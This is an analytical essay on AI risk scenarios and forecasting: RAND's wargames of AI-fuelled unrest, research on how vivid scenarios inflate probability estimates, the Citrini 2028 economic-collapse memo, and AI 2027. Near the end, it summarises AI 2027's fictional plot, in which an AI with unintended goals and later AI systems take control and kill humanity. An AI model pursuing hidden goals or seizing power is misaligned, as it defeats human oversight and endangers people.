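The designers emphasised loss of control because it could cause very great harm, though they accepted that it is unclear how it might happen.

### Seven games of AI unrest

Another game in the series comes closer to AI-driven social breakdown. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour sessions held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers, acted as members of the Principals Committee.

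In the scenario, China runs a coordinated information campaign inside the United States that exploits Americans' existing grievances about AI safety and losing jobs to AI. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. AI is therefore one of several causes of the unrest, since a foreign government is deliberately making it worse.

The players struggled to work out who was behind events in time to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks were hard to tell apart. Part of their difficulty was not knowing which rung of the escalation ladder they were on. Burning down a substation that supplies a data centre is an arson case for the police if local protesters did it, but it may be an act of war for the president to deal with if Chinese agents did.

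Players also disagreed about attribution in the Robot Insurgency games, which involved a different attack and a different attacker. This is the best supported finding because the note-takers could observe the players' difficulty directly. But the games can't show how long attribution would take in a real crisis, because the designers decide what intelligence the players receive and when.

RAND's finding about trust has weaker support. According to the players, hostile messages succeeded because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. RAND therefore recommends treating public trust as a matter of national security, with retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from AI firms. The players' explanation is plausible, but the game could not test it, because they were playing cabinet members and nobody played an ordinary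 citizen deciding what to believe.

The players also found serious gaps in coordination between the federal government and the states. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the AI systems involved. RAND recommends naming in advance who would lead the response to a campaign that crosses jurisdictions. All the roles were federal, so the games could show what federal agencies would need from the states but not what a governor would do while waiting for a federal response.

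The players doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough against such a fast campaign. They also wanted help from allies, but found that there were still no arrangements for identifying an attacker and responding together.

### What a scripted crisis can show

The information campaign led to physical attacks in all seven sessions because the designers had fixed the escalation in advance, so the result is no evidence that a real campaign would do the same. Such games may still reveal gaps in preparation, as a fire drill may reveal a door that sticks.

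A fixed script also limits what the games can show about policy. In a real crisis, a government's response to the propaganda might calm people or provoke them further. When the designers write the second turn in advance, good and bad advice in the first turn lead to the same attacks.

RAND doesn't claim to have measured the scenario's likelihood. Richard Girven, who co-wrote the report, describes the games as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy field that is "still largely speculative". RAND's summary says only that AI-fuelled campaigns "might" lead to violence faster than the country can respond. Readers may still think the sequence is probable, since detail alone can make an event seem more likely.

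The games could provide a little evidence about the sequence if a second team played China and could stop whenever it liked. The researchers could then count how often that team went on to physical attacks. Seven games would be far too few for a useful estimate. If three of the seven teams attacked, the true rate among such teams could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. American teams would also be guessing how China thinks, a mistake Kahn admitted making.

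Multiplying the estimates for each step of RAND's scenario would probably give a low probability, but a minister should not reject the recommendations for that reason. Faster attribution would also help against a Russian campaign, a domestic extremist group or an attack unrelated to AI.

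## How imagining scenarios changes experts' probabilities

After playing RAND's game of AI unrest for two hours, a person may think such unrest is more likely than before. RAND did not design its games to measure this effect, but psychologists have tested it on other topics, first with one-sentence scenarios and later with long exercises for political experts. They mostly found that imagining a scenario makes people judge it more probable, often further than logic allows. In one large experiment, however, people trained to work with scenarios made slightly better forecasts.

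### A diplomatic break, with and without an invasion

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. Everyone chose from nine answers ranging from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more".

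The group that considered only the diplomatic break gave it an average probability of 0.14%. The group that considered both the invasion and the break gave the pair an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high, although under the conjunction rule the pair can't be more probable than the break alone. Two similar questions produced smaller gaps. The averages in the table are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are.

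| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet diplomatic break | Invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices, so mentioning a price rise adds little.

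The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group in Istanbul saw only one version of the statement. This rules out a common objection to such experiments, that people who see both versions side by side may misread the shorter one, taking "a diplomatic break" to mean "a break without an invasion".

Because the forecasters were in separate groups, no individual contradicted herself, and the results don't show which group was closer to the truth. Suppose a well-informed analyst gives the invasion a 2% chance, a break after an invasion a 20% chance, and a break without one a 0.1% chance. The probability of both the invasion and the break is then 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4%, and the probability of a break with or without an invasion is about 0.5%. By her standards, the forecasters who read about Poland came close and those who didn't were much too low, perhaps because they had not thought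 of Poland. Reading a scenario can therefore correct an oversight, although it can also lead forecasters to exaggerate a probability.

Tversky and Kahneman thought exaggeration was at least part of the explanation. When people consider a cause and its effect together, they naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That conditional probability is usually much higher than the probability that both occur, so it raises their estimate.

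Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. In another of the experiments, students read about a businessman under police investigation. Some judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee, and the rest judged how likely it was that he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second group. The added motive excluded revenge, self-defence and every other reason, so it should have made the accusation less probable.

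Rewording a question can greatly reduce the error. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In the original version, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, even though the first group includes it. The share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, to 25% when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% when they did both.

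Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so these percentages don't show how often readers of ordinary scenarios make the same mistake. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Besides the conjunction error, they expected people to judge an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. An AI-driven breakdown could be of the second kind, so a reader might underestimate its probability while overestimating that of a particular story about it.

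### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler later gave a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which the theory calls its support. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

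P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s(A) and s(B) are the support for each description. "Unpacking" a description means replacing it with a list of more specific possibilities. This usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others easier to picture.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader gives "AI causes a social breakdown by 2035" a support of 1 and "AI causes no such breakdown" a support of 9. Her probability of breakdown is 1/10, or 10%. An interviewer then asks her about "a breakdown through bank failures, mass unemployment, attacks on hospitals or anything else". If this version has a support of 2.5, her answer rises to 2.5/11.5, or about 22%, although she has learned nothing about the world. If the interviewer had instead unpacked "no breakdown" by describing several ways in which governments, companies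 and voters might cope, and this had raised its support from 9 to 15, her answer would have fallen to 1/16, or about 6%.

A set of scenarios with many disasters and few recoveries could therefore raise readers' estimates of the likelihood of disaster, even if every disaster in it is plausible. The AIxrisks review, with its 95 routes to permanent catastrophe, is one such collection.

*Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes a test by Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997). Participants read about a criminal trial. Some judged the probability that it would not end in a guilty verdict, while others judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median answer was higher, even though the two descriptions cover the same outcomes.

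Perhaps people treat the mention of a possibility as a hint that the researchers consider it likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. Nobody could mistake a random digit for a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

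The theory also applies to surveys of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about 24 named risks, and naming a risk may have increased the probability that experts gave it. Probabilities that add up to more than 100% are always a mistake when only one of the listed outcomes can happen, but they would not necessarily be one in this survey, because several of the risks could cause catastrophes in the same future.

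### Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan

Philip Tetlock, an American political psychologist, found such totals among specialists and reported them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book based on about twenty years of experts' forecasts. Scenario consultants were telling clients that imagining a wider range of futures would make them less overconfident, and Tetlock wanted to know whether it did.

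He asked experts about the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. They gave probabilities for the possible outcomes, worked through detailed stories of how different outcomes might come about, and then judged the probabilities again. Since exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, the probabilities should have added up to 100%.

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to roughly 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, the economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Mind Wide Open*. Caplan gives no total for Japan, but Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* says that totals were generally significantly above 100% and grew as the scenarios became more detailed. Caplan quotes Tetlock's explanation that vivid images make the other possibilities hard to keep in mind. An expert who pictures Quebec leaving and Alberta moving closer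 to the United States may raise her probability that Canada breaks up but forget to lower her probability that it stays together.

The effect varied among experts. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes made better forecasts in most of his research, but in the scenario exercises they raised their probabilities more than hedgehogs did. Caplan reports that foxes who specialised in the country concerned were affected most. Scenarios of change also influenced experts more than scenarios in which little changed.

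One likely reason is that hedgehogs dismissed stories that didn't fit their theories. They also dismissed much real evidence, and when their forecasts turned out wrong, they revised their beliefs by only 19% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 59% for foxes. Readiness to revise beliefs helps experts learn from events, but it may also lead them to treat imagined events as evidence. Specialists may have been more affected than outsiders because they could fill in more of the details. Many AI scenarios describe drastic change and have specialists among their readers, two of the conditions under which Tetlock found the largest effect, though none of these experiments used a scenario about AI.

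### What normalising the totals repairs

The obvious fix for a total of 158% is to divide every probability by 1.58, which statisticians call normalising. In the table below, only the 158% total comes from Tetlock's exercise, and the other figures are invented.

| Outcome | Before the scenarios | After | After, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 75% | 71% | 45% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest holds together | 15% | 47% | 30% |
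| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The normalised figures obey the rules of probability, but they give Quebec's departure a 55% chance, more than twice the original 25%. If Quebec stays, as it has so far, the expert's Brier score on that question is 0.06 with her first estimate and 0.30 with the normalised one. Normalising removes the contradiction, but the stories still influence how likely each outcome seems relative to the others.

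According to LeCompte, when Tetlock's experts learned of the problem, hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during it. The foxes' final answers could therefore add up correctly and still reflect the scenarios. The same is true of answers to any survey that forces them to add up to 100, including the one by Saeri and colleagues.

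Caplan concludes that the exercises made the experts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that never happened. LeCompte is more cautious and calls the evidence for this limited. Canada and Japan are only two cases, and it was reasonable in that period to give secession a substantial chance, since Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by little more than one percentage point. The finding about totals is much stronger, because probabilities that add up to 158% would have been wrong even if Canada had broken up.

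Tetlock did find that exercises about past conditions helped experts recall their old forecasts. People tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, and the exercises partly corrected this. But when he asked experts to imagine alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%, especially among foxes.

### Schoemaker's case for scenarios

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, thought this inflation could be useful. In a 1993 article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, he argued that planners who use scenarios are using one bias to counteract another. Managers are often too sure of what will happen, and a vivid story makes them take neglected outcomes more seriously. Business students in his experiments tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after thinking through scenarios.

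Wider ranges are an improvement if the original ones were too narrow. Suppose a manager estimates 100 quantities, such as next year's sales or the price of oil, and gives a range for each that she is 90% sure contains the true value. If only 50 of the ranges do, she is badly overconfident. If imagining scenarios leads her to widen the ranges so that 70 contain the true value, she is better calibrated. But if 90 of a colleague's ranges already contained the true value, widening them would only make them less informative.

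Schoemaker's students and Tetlock's experts may therefore have reacted in much the same way but with different results, because they started from different errors. A manager who expects next year to resemble this one gives too little weight to change. Tetlock found that political forecasters generally overestimated the probability of change, and that experts did so more than well-informed people from other fields. More stories about change would make that error worse.

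It is hard to know whether experts more often underestimate or overestimate the likelihood of AI-driven social breakdown. A hospital manager who has never considered a month without computers may underestimate the possibility, and reading a scenario could improve her estimate. A researcher who has spent years reading about AI catastrophes might become less accurate after reading another scenario.

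### The Good Judgment Project's training experiment

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project tested two kinds of training. The project was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the project randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

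In scenario training, people learned to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. In probability training, they learned to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

Some participants worked alone, some could also see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. The table gives a simple average of the three groups' scores on questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for an event happening and for it not happening. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 2, and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

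| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of the question | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Over all three periods, average scores were about 5% lower with scenario training and about 13% lower with probability training than with no training. In the researchers' main analysis, which covered all the first-year questions, scenario training was significantly better than no training, and probability training was significantly better than scenario training.

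In these averages, nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, while probability training helped about as much at the end as at the beginning. Imagining several futures may have helped people most when they had little information, and less once news reports had ruled some of those futures out.

*Better forecasting*, a set of course notes, cites a later analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) that found an improvement of around 10% from each kind of training, so the size of the gap between the two is uncertain. Mellers and colleagues compared the two courses over only one year and 85 questions, because they kept only probability training for the second year.

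The project's result doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier one, and Tetlock helped design the study. Scenario training warned participants against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the same errors his experts had made about Canada. The experiment can't separate the benefit of imagining futures from the benefit of these warnings. That would have required another group who imagined the same futures without any warnings.

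The first-year forecasters were overconfident in every group, but the untrained ones were more so, which gives Schoemaker's claim some support. But the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and the evidence on longer periods is mixed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* reports that over 5 to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders.

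Training can fail on an unlikely event, as it did on one of the project's questions. Forecasters estimated the probability of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best of them started at about 20%, based on how often such incidents had happened before, and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a steady forecast of about 15%. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, scoring 1.31, which is equivalent to about 19%.

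A forecast of 15% may still have been reasonable, but a planner who had pictured warships exchanging fire would probably not have thought of a fisherman with broken glass. A probability that covered only the naval battle would have been too low for the question.

These researchers measured probabilities, ranges and memories of old forecasts, but not whether people who had imagined a disaster later prepared for it better.

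## Citrini's story of an economic collapse in 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small American research firm CitriniResearch posted *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a memo about an economic collapse caused by AI. Most readers know it as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Some investors may have found it convincing enough to sell shares the next day. The firm developed the idea with the investor Alap Shah and wrote the memo as though looking back from 30 June 2028. In the scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2% by then, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, is 38% below its October 2026 high.

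### From software discounts to a blockade

The collapse unfolds in roughly this order:

1. From 2026, AI coding tools let companies threaten to write their own software. Software suppliers have to offer discounts, so they cut staff and spend the savings on AI.
2. By early 2027, AI agents shop on consumers' behalf and look for the lowest price every time. This ruins businesses that depend on customers' habits, such as delivery apps, travel sites and insurers. The agents also avoid card fees by paying in digital currencies.
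3. White-collar workers lose their jobs, or fear they will, and spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. The economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.
4. Software companies begin to default on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Much of the money came from life insurers, and regulators start demanding that insurers hold more capital against such loans.
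5. Markets crash in November 2027.
6. House prices fall in cities with many technology and finance workers, and some borrowers with excellent credit records fall behind on their mortgages.
7. In early 2028, federal tax receipts are 12% below official projections, just as more people need government help.
8. In May 2028, protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

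The early steps also reinforce one another. When laid-off workers spend less, the companies that sell to them come under pressure, so they cut more jobs and buy more AI. The AI improves, which lets them cut still more. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake", and most of the later argument about the memo was over whether the loop really lacks one.

The November crash is the climax of the story, but Citrini spends only a few sentences on it and never says how far shares fell that month. It focuses more on the chain of loans that led to the crash. The story ends with politicians still arguing over payments to displaced workers, and Citrini warns that the fall in share prices could reach 57% if the mortgage market fails. It then reminds readers that it is really February 2026 and that they still have time to prepare.

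Citrini's memo is mainly a story of economic collapse. People have lost faith in the government's ability to rescue them and protests are growing, but the memo describes neither a failure of basic services nor general disorder. It therefore ends close to AI-driven social breakdown, with several of the causes in place.

### Invented headlines and exact figures

Citrini calls its memo "a scenario, not a prediction" in the first lines and says near the end that it is certain some of the scenario won't happen. It hopes to prepare readers for "left tail risks", an investors' term for unlikely but very large losses. It gives no probability, so readers have to judge for themselves how unlikely the scenario is.

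Readers can easily forget these warnings in the pages between them. The memo includes nine invented headlines in capital letters, credited to real organisations such as Bloomberg, Reuters and the US Department of Labor. In one of them, the software company Zendesk breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan in September 2027, and lenders come to value the loan at 58 cents on the dollar. The memo then describes how two investment firms bought Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, partly with this loan. The purchase and the loan are real and only the default is invented, but a reader who doesn't follow corporate lending couldn't tell which parts are real. The memo also attributes an invented remark about the crash to a real person, Kevin Warsh, as chair of the Federal Reserve.

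Exact figures have a similar effect. In the story, unemployment is 10.2% and new claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000 in a week. These numbers look like measurements because people are used to seeing official statistics in this form. A rate of exactly 10.2% on a particular morning is much less likely than a rate above 10% at some point in 2028, but the conjunction experiments suggest that such detail can make readers think a story more likely. As with the ladder of unrest, the whole chain is also less likely than any one of its steps.

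The firm's reputation probably helped too. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it had become the top finance publication on the newsletter site Substack after spotting early investment opportunities in AI and weight-loss drugs. That record is some evidence of good judgement about companies, but much weaker evidence of an ability to predict unemployment and house prices two years ahead.

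### The fall in share prices

On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 800 points, or less than 2%. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this "may have been" the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo "may have played a role", but that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. Lichtenberg was less careful in Fortune, writing that the memo had "spooked markets".

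Investors had other reasons to sell. The Supreme Court had just ruled most of President Trump's tariffs illegal, he had responded with steep new ones, and the European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal with the United States. People also feared that Trump would attack Iran. Krugman thought this background explained why a speculative essay with no new facts could unsettle anyone. He compared the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which alarmed Americans who were already anxious about the Depression and the approach of war.

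The size of the fall doesn't show how much of it the memo caused. A better test would be whether companies named in the memo, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell further in early trading than similar companies it left out. Even that might not settle the matter, because investors already had reason to worry about the named companies.

### Whether lost wages would mean lost demand

Krugman found it plausible that AI would quickly wipe out some businesses, as streaming wiped out video rental shops. He was "quite sure" that Citrini was wrong about the effect on the whole economy. He argued that people who lose from AI will spend less, but if AI makes companies much more productive, prices will fall and everyone else will be able to buy more. He could not think of a technological disruption that had caused a financial crisis while the disruption was still under way. The technology boom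 of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

Frank Flight, a strategist at the large trading firm Citadel Securities, made a similar argument in a report for the firm. According to Lichtenberg, Flight argued that the scenario requires wages to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their extra income. In practice, he said, companies and shareholders would reinvest or spend the profits, and governments would tax some of the money.

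An example in the memo helps to test this. A company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. If its sales hold up, the $30 million that staff lose is split equally between AI suppliers and profits. Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of that money, or $27 million. Total demand is unchanged if the suppliers and shareholders spend or invest $27 million of their gains, but it falls by $15 million if they spend or invest only $12 million.

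Flight's condition is therefore too strict. Demand can fall even if the owners of capital spend some of their gains, as long as they spend less than the workers did. But Citrini's story has its own problem. In it, technology companies still put $150–200 billion into data centres every quarter, and this spending is also demand, which pays builders, electricians and equipment makers. Total demand would collapse only if consumer spending fell by more than investment grew, and Citrini doesn't show that it would.

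Citrini argues that cutting interest rates would not help, since AI would still be able to do the work of a $180,000-a-year manager for $200 a month. That is a good reason to expect lower pay for managers, but a weaker one to expect the whole economy to shrink, because lower rates would still reduce many borrowers' payments and encourage other people to spend.

Krugman allowed for one case in which AI could cause a recession, where the companies and workers who lost out had so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but the second half of the memo focuses on debt, covering $2.5 trillion of private credit and $13 trillion of mortgages. Those totals don't show how much the likely losers owe compared with their savings. The memo's own typical borrower has put down a 20% deposit and can keep spending from savings for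 two or three quarters. Figures on debt and savings by occupation would be more useful here than either side's general argument.

Krugman also misread part of the memo. He wrote that it concentrated on the replacement of middlemen and didn't stress that of workers, but white-collar layoffs drive its feedback loop from the beginning.

Flight's evidence from the job market also fails to refute the story, but for a different reason. He pointed out that advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. Both facts count against the idea that a collapse had started by early 2026, but the authors never claimed that it had. They dated the sharp fall in job advertisements to November and December 2026, and wrote that the feedback loops "have not begun".

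Flight's argument about computing power is a stronger reply to the claim that nothing would slow the loop, because it identifies something that could. Replacing white-collar workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now. The extra demand would push up its price, and companies would keep workers wherever computing cost more than they did. Citrini assumes instead that AI keeps getting cheaper, which could be right if supply grows fast enough.

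The memo anticipated the common objection that technology always creates new jobs. It accepted that this had been true for two centuries, but argued that each new job had needed a human and that AI could now do many of the new ones as well. Flight thought many physical, personal and supervisory tasks would stay out of AI's reach. History does not clearly support either side. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, which the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it as a possible partial defence of the scenario. That period would support the claim that workers can miss out on growth for decades, but not that the economy then collapses.

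### The claims for October 2026

Most of the story takes place in 2027 and 2028, but a few specific claims in it are about October 2026. The index and bond figures below are from Kiplinger's *S&P 500 Joins Nasdaq in All-Time-High Territory*.

| In the memo | What happened |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 comes close to 8,000 | It closed at a record 7,819 on 6 October |
| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 | The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record 27,599 the same day |
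| Ten-year US government bonds yield 4.3%, and the yield starts to fall | The yield was 5.28% on 6 October |
| ServiceNow's shares fall 18% after its results | They fell 18% in after-hours trading on 28 October and closed 27% down the next day |
| ServiceNow's growth in new contract value slows from 23% to 14% | Subscription revenue, a different measure, grew 21% |

Citrini's forecast of 8,000 for the S&P 500 was nearly right, since the index was about 2% short, but its forecast of 30,000 for the Nasdaq was too optimistic, since that index was 8% short. By 26 October the S&P 500 had slipped to 7,684, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 closes up 0.67% as Nasdaq leads the broad market higher* (2026). Rising prices are weak evidence for the rest of the story, in which a crash follows the boom, because somebody who expected AI simply to make companies richer would also have predicted a boom.

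In the memo, customers of ServiceNow, which sells software for running large companies' internal operations, cut their staff and cancel software licences. ServiceNow then dismisses 15% of its own workers. The memo names one company and one month, and the after-hours fall in ServiceNow's shares matched its figure exactly. *US-Softwarekonzern ServiceNow belastet* (Schneider, Köhler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger fall by the next day's close.

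The reported reasons for the fall differed from those in the memo. Asianet Newsable's *NOW Stock Declines Double Digits After Hours On Earnings Miss* (2026) attributes it to profits below analysts' expectations, largely because ServiceNow had bought the cybersecurity company Armis. The company also expected contracted revenue to grow more slowly, which its finance chief attributed partly to customers renewing early. ServiceNow (2026) emphasised demand for its AI products and raised its annual sales target for them to $1.7 billion, from $1 billion at the start of the year.

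ServiceNow's explanation doesn't rule out the memo's mechanism, because a company has good reason not to blame a weak outlook on customers needing less of its software. finanzen.at's *ServiceNow Guides to Slower Backlog Growth* (2026) points out that the results included no growth figure without the acquisitions, so the underlying business may have grown by less than 21%. Severance costs also rose, but not nearly enough to show a 15% cut in staff. The result supports the part of the memo's story in which investors turn against software companies. It gives much less support to the later steps, in which trouble at those companies brings down insurers and the housing market.

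The claims about employment are more central to the story. In the memo, official figures published in October show fewer than 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people for each one. That implies about 9.4 million unemployed, or roughly 5.5% of an American labour force of about 170 million. The rate would then have to nearly double in 20 months to reach 10.2%. Job growth slowed more than expected in September, according to The Korea Times' *Nasdaq hits record high as investors focus on earnings* (2026). This fits the direction of the story, but job openings could still be well above 5.5 million, and one month of slower hiring doesn't show that AI was responsible.

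The bond market gave less support to the story. In the memo, bond investors foresee the loss of spending before anyone else, and the ten-year yield drops from 4.3% to 3.2% in four months. The actual yield was already a percentage point above the memo's starting point. Traders had put the chance of the Federal Reserve raising interest rates in October at 70%, and a week later, after the weak jobs figures, they still put it at 24%. Central banks usually raise rates because they are worried about inflation. If investors had expected consumer spending to collapse, they would have been betting on cuts.

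### What the prediction market is betting on

The memo gave no probability, but Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events, soon opened a contract on the "Citrini scenario", on 25 February 2026. A "yes" contract pays $1 if official or company data published before July 2028 meet at least three of five conditions, so a price of 30 cents would imply a probability of about 30%. The table compares these conditions with the end of the memo.

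| Condition | In the memo | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 10% | 10.2% | Yes |
| S&P 500 more than 30% below its level when the contract opened | 38% below its October 2026 high | Probably not |
| Home values down more than 10% in a year in at least one of six cities | Down 11% in San Francisco | Yes |
| Workers' share of national income below 50% | 46% | Probably |
| Consumer prices lower than a year earlier | No figure | Unclear |

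Even if the memo came true in every detail, the answer might be yes by only one day, because the memo's imaginary 10.2% is published on 30 June 2028, the last day that counts. The memo also measures the fall in shares from a later, higher point than the contract does. A 38% fall from about 8,000 would leave the S&P 500 at nearly 5,000. The index started 2026 at about 6,850, and if it was still around there when the contract opened, it would have to drop below about 4,800 for a yes.

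The condition on workers' income could be easier to meet than it looks. It starts from a share of 56% in 2024, but economists measure the share in several ways, and a measure that counts only employees' pay would start lower.

Kalshi based its resolution criteria only on the parts of the story that regular statistics cover, which makes the contract easy to settle. Its newsletter lists AI agents, a private credit crisis and protests on technology campuses among the scenario's main features, but the contract requires none of them, nor any involvement of AI. A banking crisis or an oil shock unrelated to AI could therefore produce a yes. The contract would also resolve to no if the same collapse came six months later, so its price is not the probability of the story in the memo.

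Kalshi nevertheless presented it that way in March 2026, when it reported that the price had risen from about 10% to over 30% and took this as a sign that the threat was more plausible than some people thought. The price was 29% on 14 June, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026). Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, an undated page of a trading app, gives 31%.

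A price of 30% is surprisingly high. If there is a 30% chance that at least three of the five conditions come true, their separate probabilities must add up to at least 3 × 30% = 90%. Even somebody certain that workers' share would fall below 50% would have to give the other four probabilities that add up to at least 60%, an average of 15% each. Yet monthly unemployment has been above 10% in only two periods since 1948, in 1982–83 and during the first months of the Covid pandemic. Falling consumer prices also look unlikely while investors are worried about inflation.

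The traders may have known something that the historical record does not show. But Octagon AI reported only $876 of trading in the 24 hours before its June reading, so few people were trading by then. Anyone who thought 30% was far too high could bet against it, but would have to leave their money in the market for up to two years to collect.

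## AI 2027 and how its predictions were graded

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, describes almost month by month how AI might come to outperform every human by the end of 2027. The writers said their goal was predictive accuracy and wanted people to test the scenario, whereas the Citrini memo was not offered as a prediction and Kalshi had to devise its own test for it. The *AI 2027* writers have since compared their early chapters with events and published the results.

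### Writing the story one step at a time

The AI Futures Project, founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The team wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending. It then threw the draft away and started again. According to the online edition, the scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

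The team published separate forecasts of computing power, security, when AI would take over coding, and how quickly AI would improve after that. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The team considered its forecasts for these years "substantially more grounded" than those for later years, because in the story AI speeds up AI research from 2027 and the old trends no longer hold.

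The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to do AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. By March OpenBrain has a system that codes better than any human, and by September it has Agent-4, which is also better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 has goals that its makers did not intend.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on, and AI systems eventually take control and kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company slows down and builds systems it can oversee. Humans survive, but a small group holds enormous power. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

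### A most likely year, but no probability for the story

The writers gave no probability for the whole path or for either ending. They said that 2027 was their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance it would have arrived, were somewhat later.

A forecaster's modal year, the single year she thinks most likely, can be years away from her median. Suppose she gives an event a 10% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Her modal year is 2027 and her median is 2029, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. Many readers of a scenario called AI 2027 could miss this, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings".

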